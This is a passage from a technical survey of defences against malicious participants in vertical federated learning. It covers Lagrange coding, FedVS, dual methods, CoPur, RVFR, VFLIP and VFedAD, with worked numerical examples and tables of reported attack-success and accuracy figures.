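In VFL, the party under suspicion supplies the data. If the financial company falsifies its customers' portfolios before the encoding, the code protects the false values as reliably as it would the true ones. The bank is then like the missile-defence processors that all agreed on a faulty radar reading.

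The code would help against a company that supplies honest features but misbehaves later, perhaps because an intruder takes over its machines during training. It would not help with new applicants, because their features were not in the encoded data.

Coding also defeats the main purpose of VFL. In the four-worker example, workers 1 and 4 each store a customer's complete record, including the bank's columns and the company's. The mixed rows offer little protection, because anyone who knows one of the two records can work out the other. This was no problem for Data and colleagues, who aimed to protect the computation, but a bank and a financial company willing to share complete records could pool their data and would not need VFL.

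Their extension to other models has the same drawback. In each step, the server picks a customer at random, recovers that customer's complete record from the workers' answers and computes the gradient itself, so it gradually collects everybody's raw data. The method can train any model, including a neural network, and needs only three times the original storage when five of the 15 workers lie.

### Lagrange coding

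*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combines error correction with secrecy. Suppose a server needs workers to square a secret number, 3, without learning it. The server picks a random slope, say 2, and gives worker $j$ the share $3+2j$. Five workers receive 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and none of them can tell the secret from its own share. In practice the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so each share looks completely random. Honest workers return the squares, 25, 49, 81, 121 and 169.

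All five answers lie on the quadratic curve $(3+2j)^2$. Any three correct answers determine the curve, and its value at $j=0$ is the result, 9. The server needs four workers if one may fail to respond, and five if one may return a wrong answer. With five, only one quadratic can pass through at least four of the answers, because any two that did would share at least three points and so be identical.

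The general condition, with $S$ now standing for the number of silent workers, is

$$(K+T-1)D+S+2f+1\le M.$$

$K$ is the number of pieces the data are split into, $T$ is the number of workers that can pool their shares without learning anything, and $D$ is the degree of the polynomial being computed. In the example, $K=T=1$ and $D=2$. The server needs one spare answer for each worker that doesn't respond and two for each worker that returns a false answer, because it can identify missing answers immediately but has to work out which answers are false.

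Yu and colleagues prove that no scheme with a linear encoding can outperform theirs when the function is linear in each of its inputs. For other polynomials, their proof of optimality covers only the case without liars. On Amazon's cloud, their method trained linear regression models 6.79 to 13.43 times as fast as uncoded training, but these gains came from not waiting for slow machines. In *Generalized Lagrange Coded Computing* (2022), Zhu, Tang and colleagues later gave each worker several coded pieces, so a system can trade communication against computation.

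Data and colleagues calculate that, when a third of the workers are corrupt, Lagrange coding needs about the same storage as their own code. Lagrange coding takes less time to encode, but its workers send more data in each round.

### FedVS

*FedVS* (Li, Yao and Liu, 2023) applies Lagrange coding to VFL. Before training, each party encodes its features into shares and sends one to every other party. In each round it does the same with its current bottom model. Each party then runs the coded models on the coded features, adds up the outputs and sends the total to the server. The server combines these totals to recover the sum of all the parties' embeddings. That sum includes even a party whose total never arrives, because the others have shares of its data and model.

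The bottom models have to be polynomials, so Li and colleagues use weighted sums of the features and their powers. Multiplying a share of the data by a share of the weights doubles the degree, so the server needs only $2(K+T-1)+1$ answers. With ten parties and $K=T=1$, up to seven parties may fail to answer.

Li and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, although participants may try to learn one another's data. Under the condition of Yu and colleagues, the seven spare answers would also be enough to correct three false ones. But Yu and colleagues have a trusted server prepare the shares, while in FedVS each party prepares its own. A Byzantine party could send out shares that don't lie on a single curve, much as the treacherous commander sends different orders to different lieutenants. This would spoil honest parties' answers too, so the server could no longer work out how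 many errors to expect from the number of dishonest answers alone.

FedVS removes the privacy problem of ordinary coded data, since up to $T$ colluding parties learn nothing from their shares. However, the server sees only the total and can't examine any one party's embeddings, so false features that a company entered at the start would be even harder to detect. The method also needs at least three parties when nobody fails, and five to correct one false answer, so it can't be used in two-party federations, which are the most common kind.

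With four parties and photographs of clothing, the polynomial models were 88.2% to 88.5% accurate, about the same as small standard networks. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, reached 90.5% to 91.5%. In separate tests on six datasets, Li and colleagues slowed half of the parties, with average delays of two to four seconds. On the four image and multi-view datasets, FedVS was more accurate than the other methods throughout training. On the two tabular datasets, methods that didn't wait for slow parties were more accurate at first, but FedVS later overtook them. None of the parties in these experiments sent false answers.

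### One shared vector

Dual methods leave each party's features at home. They start from the usual training problem for a linear model,

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(z_i)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}r_m(w_m)\quad\text{with}\quad z=\sum_{m=1}^{M}X_mw_m,$$

where $z_i$ is customer $i$'s score, $\ell_i$ is the loss for that customer and $r_m$ is a penalty on large weights. The parties depend on one another only through the equation for $z$. The standard way to separate them is to attach a price $a_i$ to each customer's part of that equation:

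$$\sum_i\ell_i(z_i)+\sum_m r_m(w_m)+a^{\top}\Big(\sum_m X_mw_m-z\Big).$$

For a fixed $a$, each party can now choose its best weights without knowing anyone else's. The best value it can reach depends on the conjugate of its penalty. The conjugate of a function $g$ is $g^*(u)=\max_v\,(u^{\top}v-g(v))$, or the upper limit if there is no maximum. Minimising over $w_m$ gives $-r_m^*(-X_m^{\top}a)$, and minimising over $z_i$ gives $-\ell_i^*(a_i)$. The best prices make the total as large as possible, which is the same as solving

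$$\min_a\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i^*(a_i)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}r_m^*(-X_m^{\top}a).$$

*Supervised Learning Under Distributed Features* (2018) describes this as a common approach when participants hold different features. *Optimization for Large-Scale Machine Learning with Distributed Features and Observations* (2016) notes that the vector $a$ has one entry per training sample, shared by all holders of that sample. Keeping the weights $w$ in the problem makes it a saddle-point problem, minimised over $w$ and maximised over $a$. *Decentralized Feature-Distributed Optimization for Generalized Linear Models* (2021) uses this form and gives every participant its own copy of $a$, though only one knows the labels. *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning*, by Beznosikov, Kormakov and colleagues, also studies VFL as a saddle-point problem.

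Each entry of $a$ has the same meaning at every party, unlike the numbers in the parties' embeddings. The third entry, for example, always refers to the third customer. In the dual, removing a Byzantine party's term from the sum gives exactly the problem of training without that party's features, so the honest solution has the same accuracy as a model trained without them.

### Where robust aggregation is still biased

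The parties now share the variable $a$, but each has its own function of it. When party $m$ has chosen its best weights for the current $a$, the gradient of its term is $-X_mw_m$, the negative of its contribution to the scores. These contributions are supposed to differ, since each party adds its own information.

Suppose three honest parties have features 1, 1 and 2 for a single customer whose label is 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and each party's penalty is $\tfrac12w_m^2$. The dual problem is then to minimise

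$$\tfrac12a^2+a+\tfrac12(1+1+4)a^2.$$

The solution is $a=-1/7$, which gives a score of about 0.86. Suppose the server guards against liars by using three times the median contribution instead of the sum. It then settles at $a=-1/4$, where the parties contribute 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The server computes a score of 0.75, but the model's actual score is 1.5. This error occurs even though every party is honest, because the median rule treats the most informative party as an outlier.

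*A Byzantine-Resilient Dual Subgradient Method for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yuan, Wu and Ling, 2022) applies the dual approach to training with Byzantine participants. A subgradient takes the place of a gradient where a function has a corner. In an ordinary dual subgradient method, each party works out its best weights for the current $a$ and sends its contribution to the scores. The server then uses the total to adjust $a$. A Byzantine-resilient version has to limit the effect of false contributions without excluding honest ones that are unusual.

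In *Byzantine-robust distributed vertical learning over time-varying networks*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) study networks in which the participants that can exchange messages change over time. According to the abstract, they use the dual problem, an $\ell_1$ penalty, robust stochastic aggregation and proximal gradient descent. Proximal methods take an ordinary gradient step for the smooth part of a problem and handle the non-smooth part separately.

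In robust stochastic aggregation, each participant typically keeps its own copy of the shared vector and pays a penalty for differing from its neighbours. If the bank's copy is $a^{(0)}$ and party $m$'s is $a^{(m)}$, the penalty is

$$\rho\,\big\lVert a^{(0)}-a^{(m)}\big\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences multiplied by a constant $\rho$. An absolute value has the same slope however large the difference is. A neighbour that reports a million therefore pulls on the bank's copy no harder than one that reports a slightly higher number than the bank's, and the pull on each entry can't exceed $\rho$.

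A smaller $\rho$ limits a Byzantine party's influence, but it can also cut into honest parties' contributions. In the example, the third party's contribution at the correct solution is $4/7$, or about 0.57, so $\rho$ must be at least that large for the contribution to count in full. A fourth, Byzantine party can then have just as much influence. By reporting a very high value, it moves $a$ from $-0.14$ to $-0.06$, and the honest parties' score for the customer falls from 0.86 to 0.37. The more the parties differ in how much they contribute, the larger $\rho$ must be, and the more influence a Byzantine party can have.

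Wang and colleagues prove that the fixed points of their algorithm are the solutions of the dual problem, and they give upper bounds on its error for constant and decreasing step sizes. These bounds are weaker than the exact recovery that Data and colleagues prove, but the algorithm doesn't require the parties to share their data with one another. The abstract also reports simulations that support the algorithm, but gives no numbers.

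### Limits of the dual approach

The dual problem has the same optimal value as the original one only under certain conditions, mainly that the losses and penalties are convex. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions, but neural networks do not, so the proofs don't apply to the image models in most of the attack experiments. The bank and the company could train neural bottom models first, freeze them and use a dual method only for the final linear layer, but a Byzantine party could already have corrupted its embeddings by then.

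The shared vector can also be very long. The company may have only 20 features, and so 20 weights, but if it shares a million customers, every copy of $a$ has a million entries. A liar can pull on each entry with strength $\rho$. With $N$ customers, the total pull has Euclidean length $\rho\sqrt{N}$, which is $1{,}000\rho$ in this example.

The vector also reveals information about the labels. At the solution, $a_i$ is the slope of customer $i$'s loss, and in logistic regression its sign reveals the label, as the gradient did in the small loan model. Anyone with a copy of the vector can therefore tell who repaid, including parties that never had the labels. The backdoor experiments showed that some attackers need only one known customer from the target class, and a dual method could identify every customer in that class for them.

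Like the coding methods, the dual methods protect only training. *Supervised Learning Under Distributed Features* notes that users often care more about the model's weights than about the dual variables. A new applicant has no entry in $a$, so the bank needs the company to apply its weights to the applicant's features, and it still has to trust the result the company reports.

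## Recovering corrupted embeddings from redundancy between participants

Coding methods create redundancy by mixing and copying the parties' records, which gives up most of the privacy that VFL offers. A less intrusive approach uses the overlap that the parties' features already have. *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to both training and prediction, and *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) develops the prediction half further. Both methods allow neural bottom models and try to repair a false embedding, so that the bank still gets the right prediction for the applicant.

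### A surface and a few corrupted blocks

For each customer, the server stacks the $M$ embeddings into one vector $h$, in which party $m$'s block is $h^{(m)}$. If the parties' features overlap, honest vectors occupy only a small part of the space. In the earlier example with two hidden numbers, four parties report $u$, $v$, $u+v$ and $u-v$, so an honest $h$ always lies on a two-dimensional plane. With real data, the surface is usually curved, and honest vectors lie near it instead of exactly on it.

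A Byzantine party can change every number in its own block by any amount, but it can't touch anyone else's. The server therefore receives

$$h=h^*+e,$$

where $h^*$ is the honest vector and $e$ is zero outside the liars' $f$ blocks. Liu and colleagues call such an error block-sparse.

Ideally, the server would look for the point on the surface that disagrees with the fewest parties. That search is NP-hard, so both methods minimise a sum of distances instead:

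$$\min_{p\in\mathcal S}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert h^{(m)}-p^{(m)}\big\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the surface. If every party reported a copy of one number, the solution would be the median of the reports. The formula extends the median to parties with different features, because it compares each report with what the others imply about it.

The server learns the surface with an autoencoder, which squeezes each vector through a shorter code and so rebuilds only vectors near the surface well. CoPur allows for small reconstruction errors. With $R(l)$ for the rebuilt version of a vector $l$, it solves

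$$\min_l\ \sum_{m}\big\lVert h^{(m)}-l^{(m)}\big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{m}\big\lVert R(l)^{(m)}-l^{(m)}\big\rVert\le\delta,$$

and passes $R(l)$ to the top model. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the program first searches along the surface for up to 100 steps and then refines the result for about 10. Each prediction takes a few seconds, which would suit a loan application better than a card payment.

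### Why projection fails

Passing $h$ through the autoencoder once and using the output would be simpler, but one badly corrupted embedding would then outweigh several honest ones. This is because a single pass roughly projects $h$ onto the surface, and a projection minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. Earlier researchers had used this method to clean up doctored images.

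Take the four parties again, with $u=3$ and $v=1$. The honest reports are 3, 1, 4 and 2. Suppose the first party flips the sign of its report and multiplies it by 10, which gives $-30$:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Received | −30 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Projection | −8 | 1 | −7 | −9 |
| Smallest sum of distances | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The projection spreads the error from the false value to two honest parties and reverses the sign of their values. Its squared distances from the received values add up to 726, compared with 1,089 for the honest values, so it is the better fit by that measure. Without squaring, the distances add up to 44 for the projection and 33 for the honest values, so the honest values fit better.

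For a flat surface, with $P$ for the projection,

$$P(h^*+e)=h^*+Pe.$$

The remaining error $Pe$ grows in proportion to the error $e$ that the attacker introduces, unless $e$ is perpendicular to the surface. Liu and colleagues designed the sign-flipping attack to exploit this. The attacker sends $-A$ times its true embedding, where $A$ is an amplification factor, and does not need to know anything about the model, the labels or the other parties. Because the false embedding is a multiple of the true one, $e$ tends to have a large component along the surface.

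### The recovery theorem

The sum of distances finds the truth only if the honest parties hold enough of the relevant information. Suppose the autoencoder reproduces honest vectors exactly. Take any two different points on the surface and let $v$ be their difference. CoPur recovers $h^*$ exactly, however large the lies are, if

$$\sum_{m\notin C}\lVert v^{(m)}\rVert>\sum_{m\in C}\lVert v^{(m)}\rVert$$

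for every such $v$ and every group $C$ of $f$ parties. In words, no $f$ parties may hold half or more of the difference between two possible customers.

The proof compares the true point with any other point on the surface. If the server moves from the true point to the other point, its distance from each honest report rises from zero to $\lVert v^{(m)}\rVert$. Its distance from a liar's report may fall, but by at most that liar's $\lVert v^{(m)}\rVert$. When the honest parties' total is larger than the liars' for every such move, any move away from the true point increases the sum of distances.

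The four-party example just misses this condition. Suppose the third party reports 14 instead of 4. The true values $u=3$ and $v=1$ give a total distance of 10. The false values $u=8$ and $v=6$ match the third and fourth reports but miss each of the other two by 5, which also gives 10. The server can't choose between them, because the third party accounts for exactly half of the total difference between the two candidates. Counting disagreements would identify the true values, since they differ from one report and the false values differ from two. The faster calculation therefore needs somewhat more redundancy than the exhaustive search.

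CoPur also handles parties that send nothing. The server leaves their blocks out of the sum, and the condition applies only to the parties that responded. If none of those parties lies, it is enough that any two different points on the surface differ in at least one responding party's block.

When the autoencoder makes errors of up to $\delta$, the guarantee is weaker. If the honest side exceeds the other by more than $2\delta$ for all pairs of points more than $\Delta$ apart, the vector that reaches the top model is within $\Delta$ of the one an honest vector would have produced. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the top model makes the same prediction everywhere within that radius. Liu and colleagues propose ensuring this with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. They left smoothing out of their reported results because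 it changed accuracy by less than about a percentage point.

### How much overlap the theorem requires

Liu and colleagues note that CoPur can tolerate corruption of almost half of the parties if all parties hold the same embeddings. Every block of $v$ then has the same length, and the condition reduces to $M-f>f$.

The number of corrupt parties that can be tolerated falls quickly as overlap decreases. As with the hacked sensors, tolerating $f$ corrupt parties requires every difference between two customers to be visible to at least $2f+1$ parties. With four corrupt parties among ten, every difference must be visible to at least nine.

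CoPur therefore can't correct the company's lies about loan applicants who differ only in their portfolios, because only the company has the data that distinguishes them.

The network sizes allow a rough check on whether the theorem covers the experiments. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags, the supplement lists four parties with embeddings of 60 numbers each and an autoencoder with a code of 150 numbers. To tolerate any one liar, two parties' 120 numbers would have to determine the whole point. That is impossible if the surface has 150 dimensions, though the autoencoder may not use all of its code. On ExtraSensory, a set of phone and watch measurements, ten parties send 32 numbers each. If the surface has 150 dimensions there too, the theorem can cover at most two liars, because with three, four parties' 128 numbers would have to determine the point.

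A weaker guarantee may still hold. Liu and colleagues point out that once the attacker has chosen its parties, the inequality needs to hold only for that group. The server might then be safe from lies by party 4 but not from lies by party 1. It would also be hard to determine which parties' lies the server can withstand, because Liu and colleagues can calculate the necessary constant only in extreme cases, such as identical embeddings. CoPur's title calls the method certifiably robust, but they don't calculate a certificate for any trained model in their experiments.

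### Clean training

CoPur assumes that nobody interfered with training. This is reasonable in its original setting, where one organisation owns all the sensors and can protect them until it deploys them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a malicious party in VFL would probably attack during both training and prediction.

Such a party could cause the autoencoder to learn a false surface. Suppose the company sends "safe" embeddings for many risky customers during training. The autoencoder learns that risky bank records often occur with a safe portfolio, so it does not correct the "safe" embedding that the company later sends for a risky paying customer.

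Consistent cheating may be less of a problem for CoPur, though nobody appears to have tested this. Tasneem's attacker swaps whole clusters during training and sends the correct embeddings afterwards. CoPur would treat these as errors and, if the other parties held enough overlapping information, replace them with the swapped versions that the top model was trained on.

### RVFR's four stages

RVFR is designed to learn the right surface even when some of the training data is false. It assumes that a few parties plant a backdoor by falsifying a small share of the samples and behave normally on the rest.

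1. **Separate training.** The server trains each party's bottom model on its own, with a temporary top model, and records the final embeddings. A malicious party therefore can't distort the gradients that the others receive.
2. **Learning the surface.** The server disconnects from the parties and trains an autoencoder on the recorded embeddings. As it does so, it splits them into a part that fits the surface and a part that is zero for most customers.
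3. **Purification.** The server repairs each customer's vector by minimising the sum of distances to the parties' blocks.
4. **Server training.** The server trains the final top model on the repaired vectors and the labels.

At prediction time, the server repeats the purification and passes the result to the top model.

Separate training can discard useful information, which the proofs don't account for. In the earlier example, where the label depends on whether two parties' features differ, nothing in separate training would lead either bottom model to preserve its feature, and the final top model could not recover the lost information.

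The second stage builds on robust principal component analysis, a method for finding a flat surface in data with outliers. Put the customers' vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$. The linear method solves

$$\min_{L,E}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E_i\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad H=L+E.$$

The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which favours a low-dimensional surface. The second is the sum of the lengths of the columns of $E$, which favours errors confined to a few customers. RVFR replaces the first term with a penalty on the autoencoder's code and alternates between updating $L$ and the network.

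### How much poisoning RVFR allows

For the linear method, Liu and colleagues use an existing theorem. Let $b$ be the share of poisoned samples and $r$ the number of dimensions of the true surface. The method finds that surface exactly if

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\le\frac{9/121}{\mu r}.$$

The number $\mu$ measures how evenly the clean samples support the surface. It is 1 when they all contribute equally and rises when only a few samples define one of the surface's directions. An attacker could erase such a direction by corrupting those few samples.

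With $\mu r=10$, the right-hand side is about 0.0074, so an attacker may poison at most about 0.7% of the samples. Even the most favourable case, a single dimension with perfectly even support, allows only 6.9%.

Some of the backdoor attacks described earlier stay below these limits. Qiu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, which satisfies the condition for $\mu r$ up to about 74. To reach a success rate of 85%, BadVFL had to alter a tenth of the target class, or 1% of the training set, which already exceeds the limit at $\mu r=10$. The defence may still work above the limit, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

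Liu and colleagues prove that their autoencoder finds the same surface as the linear method if it has no non-linear steps, its weights are orthonormal, its code has exactly $r$ numbers and training reaches the best possible solution. The networks in their experiments are non-linear, so the proof supports the design but does not cover the experiments.

Their purification theorem resembles CoPur's. It assumes that the autoencoder has learned the right surface, and it requires more than $M/2$ honest parties.

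### RVFR's results

The experiments repeat the 2020 backdoor attack on NUS-WIDE, in which a party with text features tries to make the model predict "buildings". In the two-party setup, one party holds the image features and the other holds the text features. In the four-party setup, two parties share the image features and two share the text features, and one of the text parties attacks.

| | No defence | Noisy gradients | Sparse gradients | RVFR |
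|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, two parties | 99.3% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary accuracy, two parties | 86.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Backdoor success, four parties | 49.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary accuracy, four parties | 86.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |

RVFR stopped the backdoor most often in both settings. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points with two parties and by 2.9 with four.

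The two-party result is surprising because one honest party out of two isn't a majority and the recovery theorem doesn't apply. If both parties use the same scale and their reports conflict, repairing either one takes an equally large change, so the server has the same tie as with A and B earlier.

If the parties use different scales, the server favours the one with the larger numbers. Suppose the image party outputs 1 for buildings and $-1$ for animals, while the text party has used 3 and $-3$ from the start. For a photograph of an animal, the image party sends $-1$ and the text party falsely sends 3. Accepting "buildings" means changing the image party's report by 2, while accepting "animals" means changing the text party's by 6. The server chooses the smaller change, so it wrongly accepts "buildings". A malicious party could therefore gain influence by enlarging all its embeddings during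 training. The server could rescale the embeddings to prevent this, but with two parties that only restores the tie.

So the drop in the backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 9.5% probably has other causes. The gradient defences don't recover corrupted embeddings either, yet sparse gradients alone cut the success rate to 23.5%, so this backdoor seems fairly easy to disrupt. Separate training may account for much of the rest of the drop. The attacker has to freeze its bottom model before the final top model exists, and that top model then learns from samples in which the trigger appears with the correct label. Liu and colleagues did not test the stages one at a time, so their figures can't show how much purification contributed.

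The table also doesn't give the accuracy on samples with the trigger. A model that stops classifying an animal as a building may classify it as water instead. Zhao and colleagues argue that recovery has failed if it doesn't restore the correct prediction. Their benchmark of eight defences does not include RVFR or CoPur.

### CoPur's results

CoPur's experiments measure whether the final prediction is right. On NUS-WIDE, the fourth party holds half of the text features and attacks after clean training. In the targeted attack, it knows the top model and the other parties' embeddings, and it adjusts its embedding, with no limit on size, until the top model predicts "grass". In the flipping attack, it sends $-10$ times its true embedding. In some runs, the first party, which holds more than half of the image features, also sends nothing during the attack.

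| Attack | No defence | Projection | Random subsets | Adversarial training | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 4.5% | 81.3% | 65.3% | 8.0% | 83.7% |
| Targeted, party 1 silent | 4.2% | 70.7% | 60.9% | 4.6% | 71.8% |
| Flipping | 68.4% | 64.3% | 77.2% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Flipping, party 1 silent | 61.7% | 52.1% | 73.6% | 69.2% | 74.1% |

The random-subsets defence predicts from randomly chosen groups of parties and takes a majority vote. Adversarial training exposes the top model to attacked embeddings in advance.

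CoPur has the highest accuracy in every row, but at least one simpler defence always comes within 2.4 points of it. Its main advantage on this dataset is consistency across attacks. Projection nearly matches CoPur against the targeted attack but does worse against flipping than using no defence, while adversarial training does the reverse.

The targeted attack is also not the hardest test of CoPur, because the attacker follows the gradient of the top model and ignores the purification step in front of it. An attacker that knew about CoPur would look for a false embedding that survives purification, such as one close to the surface.

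CoPur's lead was larger on ExtraSensory, where the model predicts whether a phone's owner is sitting. When the tenth party made a targeted attack, CoPur's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 59.6% for the next-best defence and 40.4% with no defence. CoPur was also more accurate than the undefended model when there was no attack (85.7% compared with 83.5%), perhaps because the autoencoder removes some ordinary sensor noise.

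CoPur also withstood three flipping parties out of ten, and its accuracy dropped clearly only when a fourth party flipped too. The first three supplied the phone's status, conditions such as light and air pressure, and the time of day, and the fourth supplied audio. The party supplying the phone's accelerometer data, which is a better indicator of whether someone is sitting, was honest in both cases.

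The audio and phone-status parties contribute little that a defence could save, since the undefended model still reached 83.2% when both sent nothing. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy without each attacking party, but a server that knew the attackers and left them out would probably have done about as well as CoPur. CoPur's advantage is that it doesn't need to know who they are. A harder test would make the party whose features matter most the attacker, since the financial company is in that position.

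### When clients hold whole classifiers

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) tested CoPur in *Robust Federated Inference* with 17 clients that classified images or news articles. On CIFAR-10, a flipping attack reduced CoPur's accuracy nearly to chance when they raised the amplification factor from 1 to 16 or the number of attackers from one to four. They attribute this to CoPur's use of unbounded scores, which lets an attacker send arbitrarily large values.

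CoPur's theorem allows corruption of any size, which this result seems to contradict. The most likely explanation is that the theorem's conditions did not hold. The clients had trained on different mixtures of classes, so their honest answers differed and the autoencoder may have learned the surface poorly. The theorem also describes the best solution to CoPur's optimisation problem, whereas the program takes a limited number of steps and may stop at a different solution if a very large corruption gives it a bad starting point. Dhasade and colleagues allowed 10 to 40 steps, so they did not simply cut the search short. CoPur held up better on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

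In this setting, unlike in VFL, each client has a complete classifier, sees the whole input and returns a probability for every class. Because all 17 clients perform the same classification task, the server can combine their outputs with a median or a trimmed mean, as in HFL.

Even then, a good average doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the honest average gives two classes 50% and 49%, a tiny error can reverse them. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as the average of all the uncorrupted answers whenever the gap between the top two classes exceeds

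$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa M}{M-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{M-f}}\right)\sigma,\qquad \kappa=\frac{6f}{M-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{M-2f}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities for the class on which they differ most. With four attackers among 17 clients, the gap must exceed about $5.6\sigma$. The gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee requires $\sigma$ to be below 0.18 even when the average gives one class a probability of 1.

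Their own defence, DeepSet-TM, passes each client's probabilities through one small network, takes a trimmed mean of the outputs and feeds it to another network. They train it on simulated attacks. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst of six attacks was 48.2%, compared with 27.8% for the median. But DeepSet-TM can use one network for every client only because the clients' outputs have the same meaning, so it can't replace CoPur where one party reports on savings and another on share trading. The results do suggest that CoPur may perform poorly when honest vectors don't fit its surface well.

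### Attackers that choose their targets

A server that can correct false messages from some parties but not others is vulnerable to an attacker that can find out which parties' messages it can't correct. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker that intercepts messages between the parties and the server. The attacker can alter messages from only a few parties at a time, but it can choose different parties in each round.

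The attacker doesn't know in advance which group of parties is best to corrupt, so it tries various groups, records how often each attack succeeds, and soon concentrates on the groups whose best results at least match the current leader's average. This saves a great deal of trial and error, since there are 3,276 ways to choose three parties out of 28.

Yao and colleagues tested three defences on FashionMNIST with seven parties. Projection through an autoencoder worked best and cut the success rate of untargeted attacks by 35% to 72%, but some attacks still succeeded. The attacker needs a lot of access. It sees every prediction and may query the server up to 2,000 times per sample. A bank that returned no predictions to its partners would deny the attacker most of this feedback.

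Yao and colleagues cite CoPur but did not test it. Their attacker changes an embedding by at most 10% or 30% of the range of its values. CoPur has its clearest advantage over projection when lies are large, and its theorem allows an error of $\Delta$ in any case, so a small, well-aimed change might still alter the prediction. Like CoPur, learned purifiers such as *VFLIP* (2024) also need clean embeddings to learn from. Zhao and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the bank would have to get those embeddings from the parties it suspects.

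## Experiments with detection, filtering and adversarial training

RVFR and CoPur have recovery theorems, but the evidence for most other defences is experimental. Normalisation and dropout restrict every party equally, whereas most later defences look for particular embeddings, customers or parties that the server should distrust, then remove or replace them.

### Predicting each party from the others

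Zhao and colleagues point out that the active party has one advantage over its attackers: it receives everyone's embeddings, while each passive party has only its own. It can therefore check whether the embeddings are consistent with one another. VFLIP does this with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. After federated training, the server trains the autoencoder on the embeddings from the last round, alternating between reconstructing one party's embedding from all the others and reconstructing it from a single other party's.

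When a new applicant arrives, the server predicts party $m$'s embedding from party $j$'s alone and measures the error:

$$s_{j\to m}=\big\lVert h^{(m)}-\hat h^{(j\to m)}\big\rVert.$$

An error above a threshold, usually two standard deviations above the average error on the training data, counts as one vote against party $m$. If a party gets more than $M/2$ votes, the server deletes its embedding. The autoencoder then rebuilds the full set of embeddings from those that remain, and the top model uses the rebuilt set to make its prediction.

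The server doesn't need to find clean embeddings to train the autoencoder. In the experiments, the autoencoder was trained on embeddings from the last training round, including the poisoned ones. The method can still work because the financial company can't change labels, so it attaches its backdoor trigger only to customers who repaid. The autoencoder then learns to associate the trigger with the other parties' embeddings of good payers. When the company later sends the trigger for a risky applicant, the other parties' embeddings lead the autoencoder to predict something different.

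VFLIP's voting rule needs several honest parties. With two parties, each can get at most one vote against it, and deleting an embedding takes more than one, so VFLIP cannot identify an attacker in the most common kind of VFL. With four parties, deletion takes votes from all three other parties. With eight parties, it takes five votes, which equals the number of honest parties if three collude.

*VFLIP* tested one attacker among four parties and three colluding attackers among eight, on three image collections, NUS-WIDE and a bank's telemarketing records. The attacks were VILLAIN and BadVFL, which is different from Naseri and colleagues' attack of the same name. Across the 20 four-party settings, VFLIP cut the average attack success rate from 79% to 7%. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset. Against the three colluders, who succeeded at least 98% of the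 time without a defence, it cut the success rate to between 2% and 18% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Pruning the top model, a standard defence for ordinary networks, left the colluders' success rate at 91% or more.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) retested VFLIP against its own defence and found that VFLIP weakens attacks, but less than its original paper reported. With one attacker among four parties, five attacks on four image datasets succeeded between 7% and 32% of the time. With three attackers among eight parties, VILLAIN succeeded 23% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 6% in the original paper. VFLIP also lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 8 points under VILLAIN, which Dou and colleagues attribute to honest embeddings being wrongly flagged as malicious.

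They report 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for bottom models made of four fully connected layers. Such networks usually score well below 70% on this dataset, so either the description or the result may be wrong.

### Removing suspicious records from training

*VFedAD* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) screens customer records before training, without labels or clean examples. Each party runs its features through a small network and sends the server a short vector for every customer. The networks are trained to give the same customer similar vectors at different parties, and to make one party's vector predictable from another's. A customer's anomaly score is the sum of the prediction errors and the distances to the five most similar customers. The server removes the customers with the highest scores and passes the rest to any VFL method.

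Predicting every party from every other would take $M(M-1)$ extra networks for $M$ parties. Lai and colleagues instead arrange the parties in a ring, where each party predicts the next and the last predicts the first. With six parties, the ring takes six networks instead of 30, and it detected false records about equally well.

The main tests used three small image collections of 210 to 1,474 pictures, with five or six parties that each held a different set of measurements of the same picture. The false records contained noise, another picture's features or features copied from a target class. VFedAD scored a false record above a genuine one 91% to 97% of the time. The next table gives the accuracy of one VFL method when 15% of the records were false:

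| Dataset | No screening | Top 15% of scores removed | No false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRC-v1 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| AWA-10 | 36.7% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
| Caltech-7 | 92.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

Here the server removed exactly as many records as the attacker had falsified, a number a real bank wouldn't know. Lai and colleagues also measured accuracy on the remaining records, so some of the gain may come from discarding pictures that were hard to classify.

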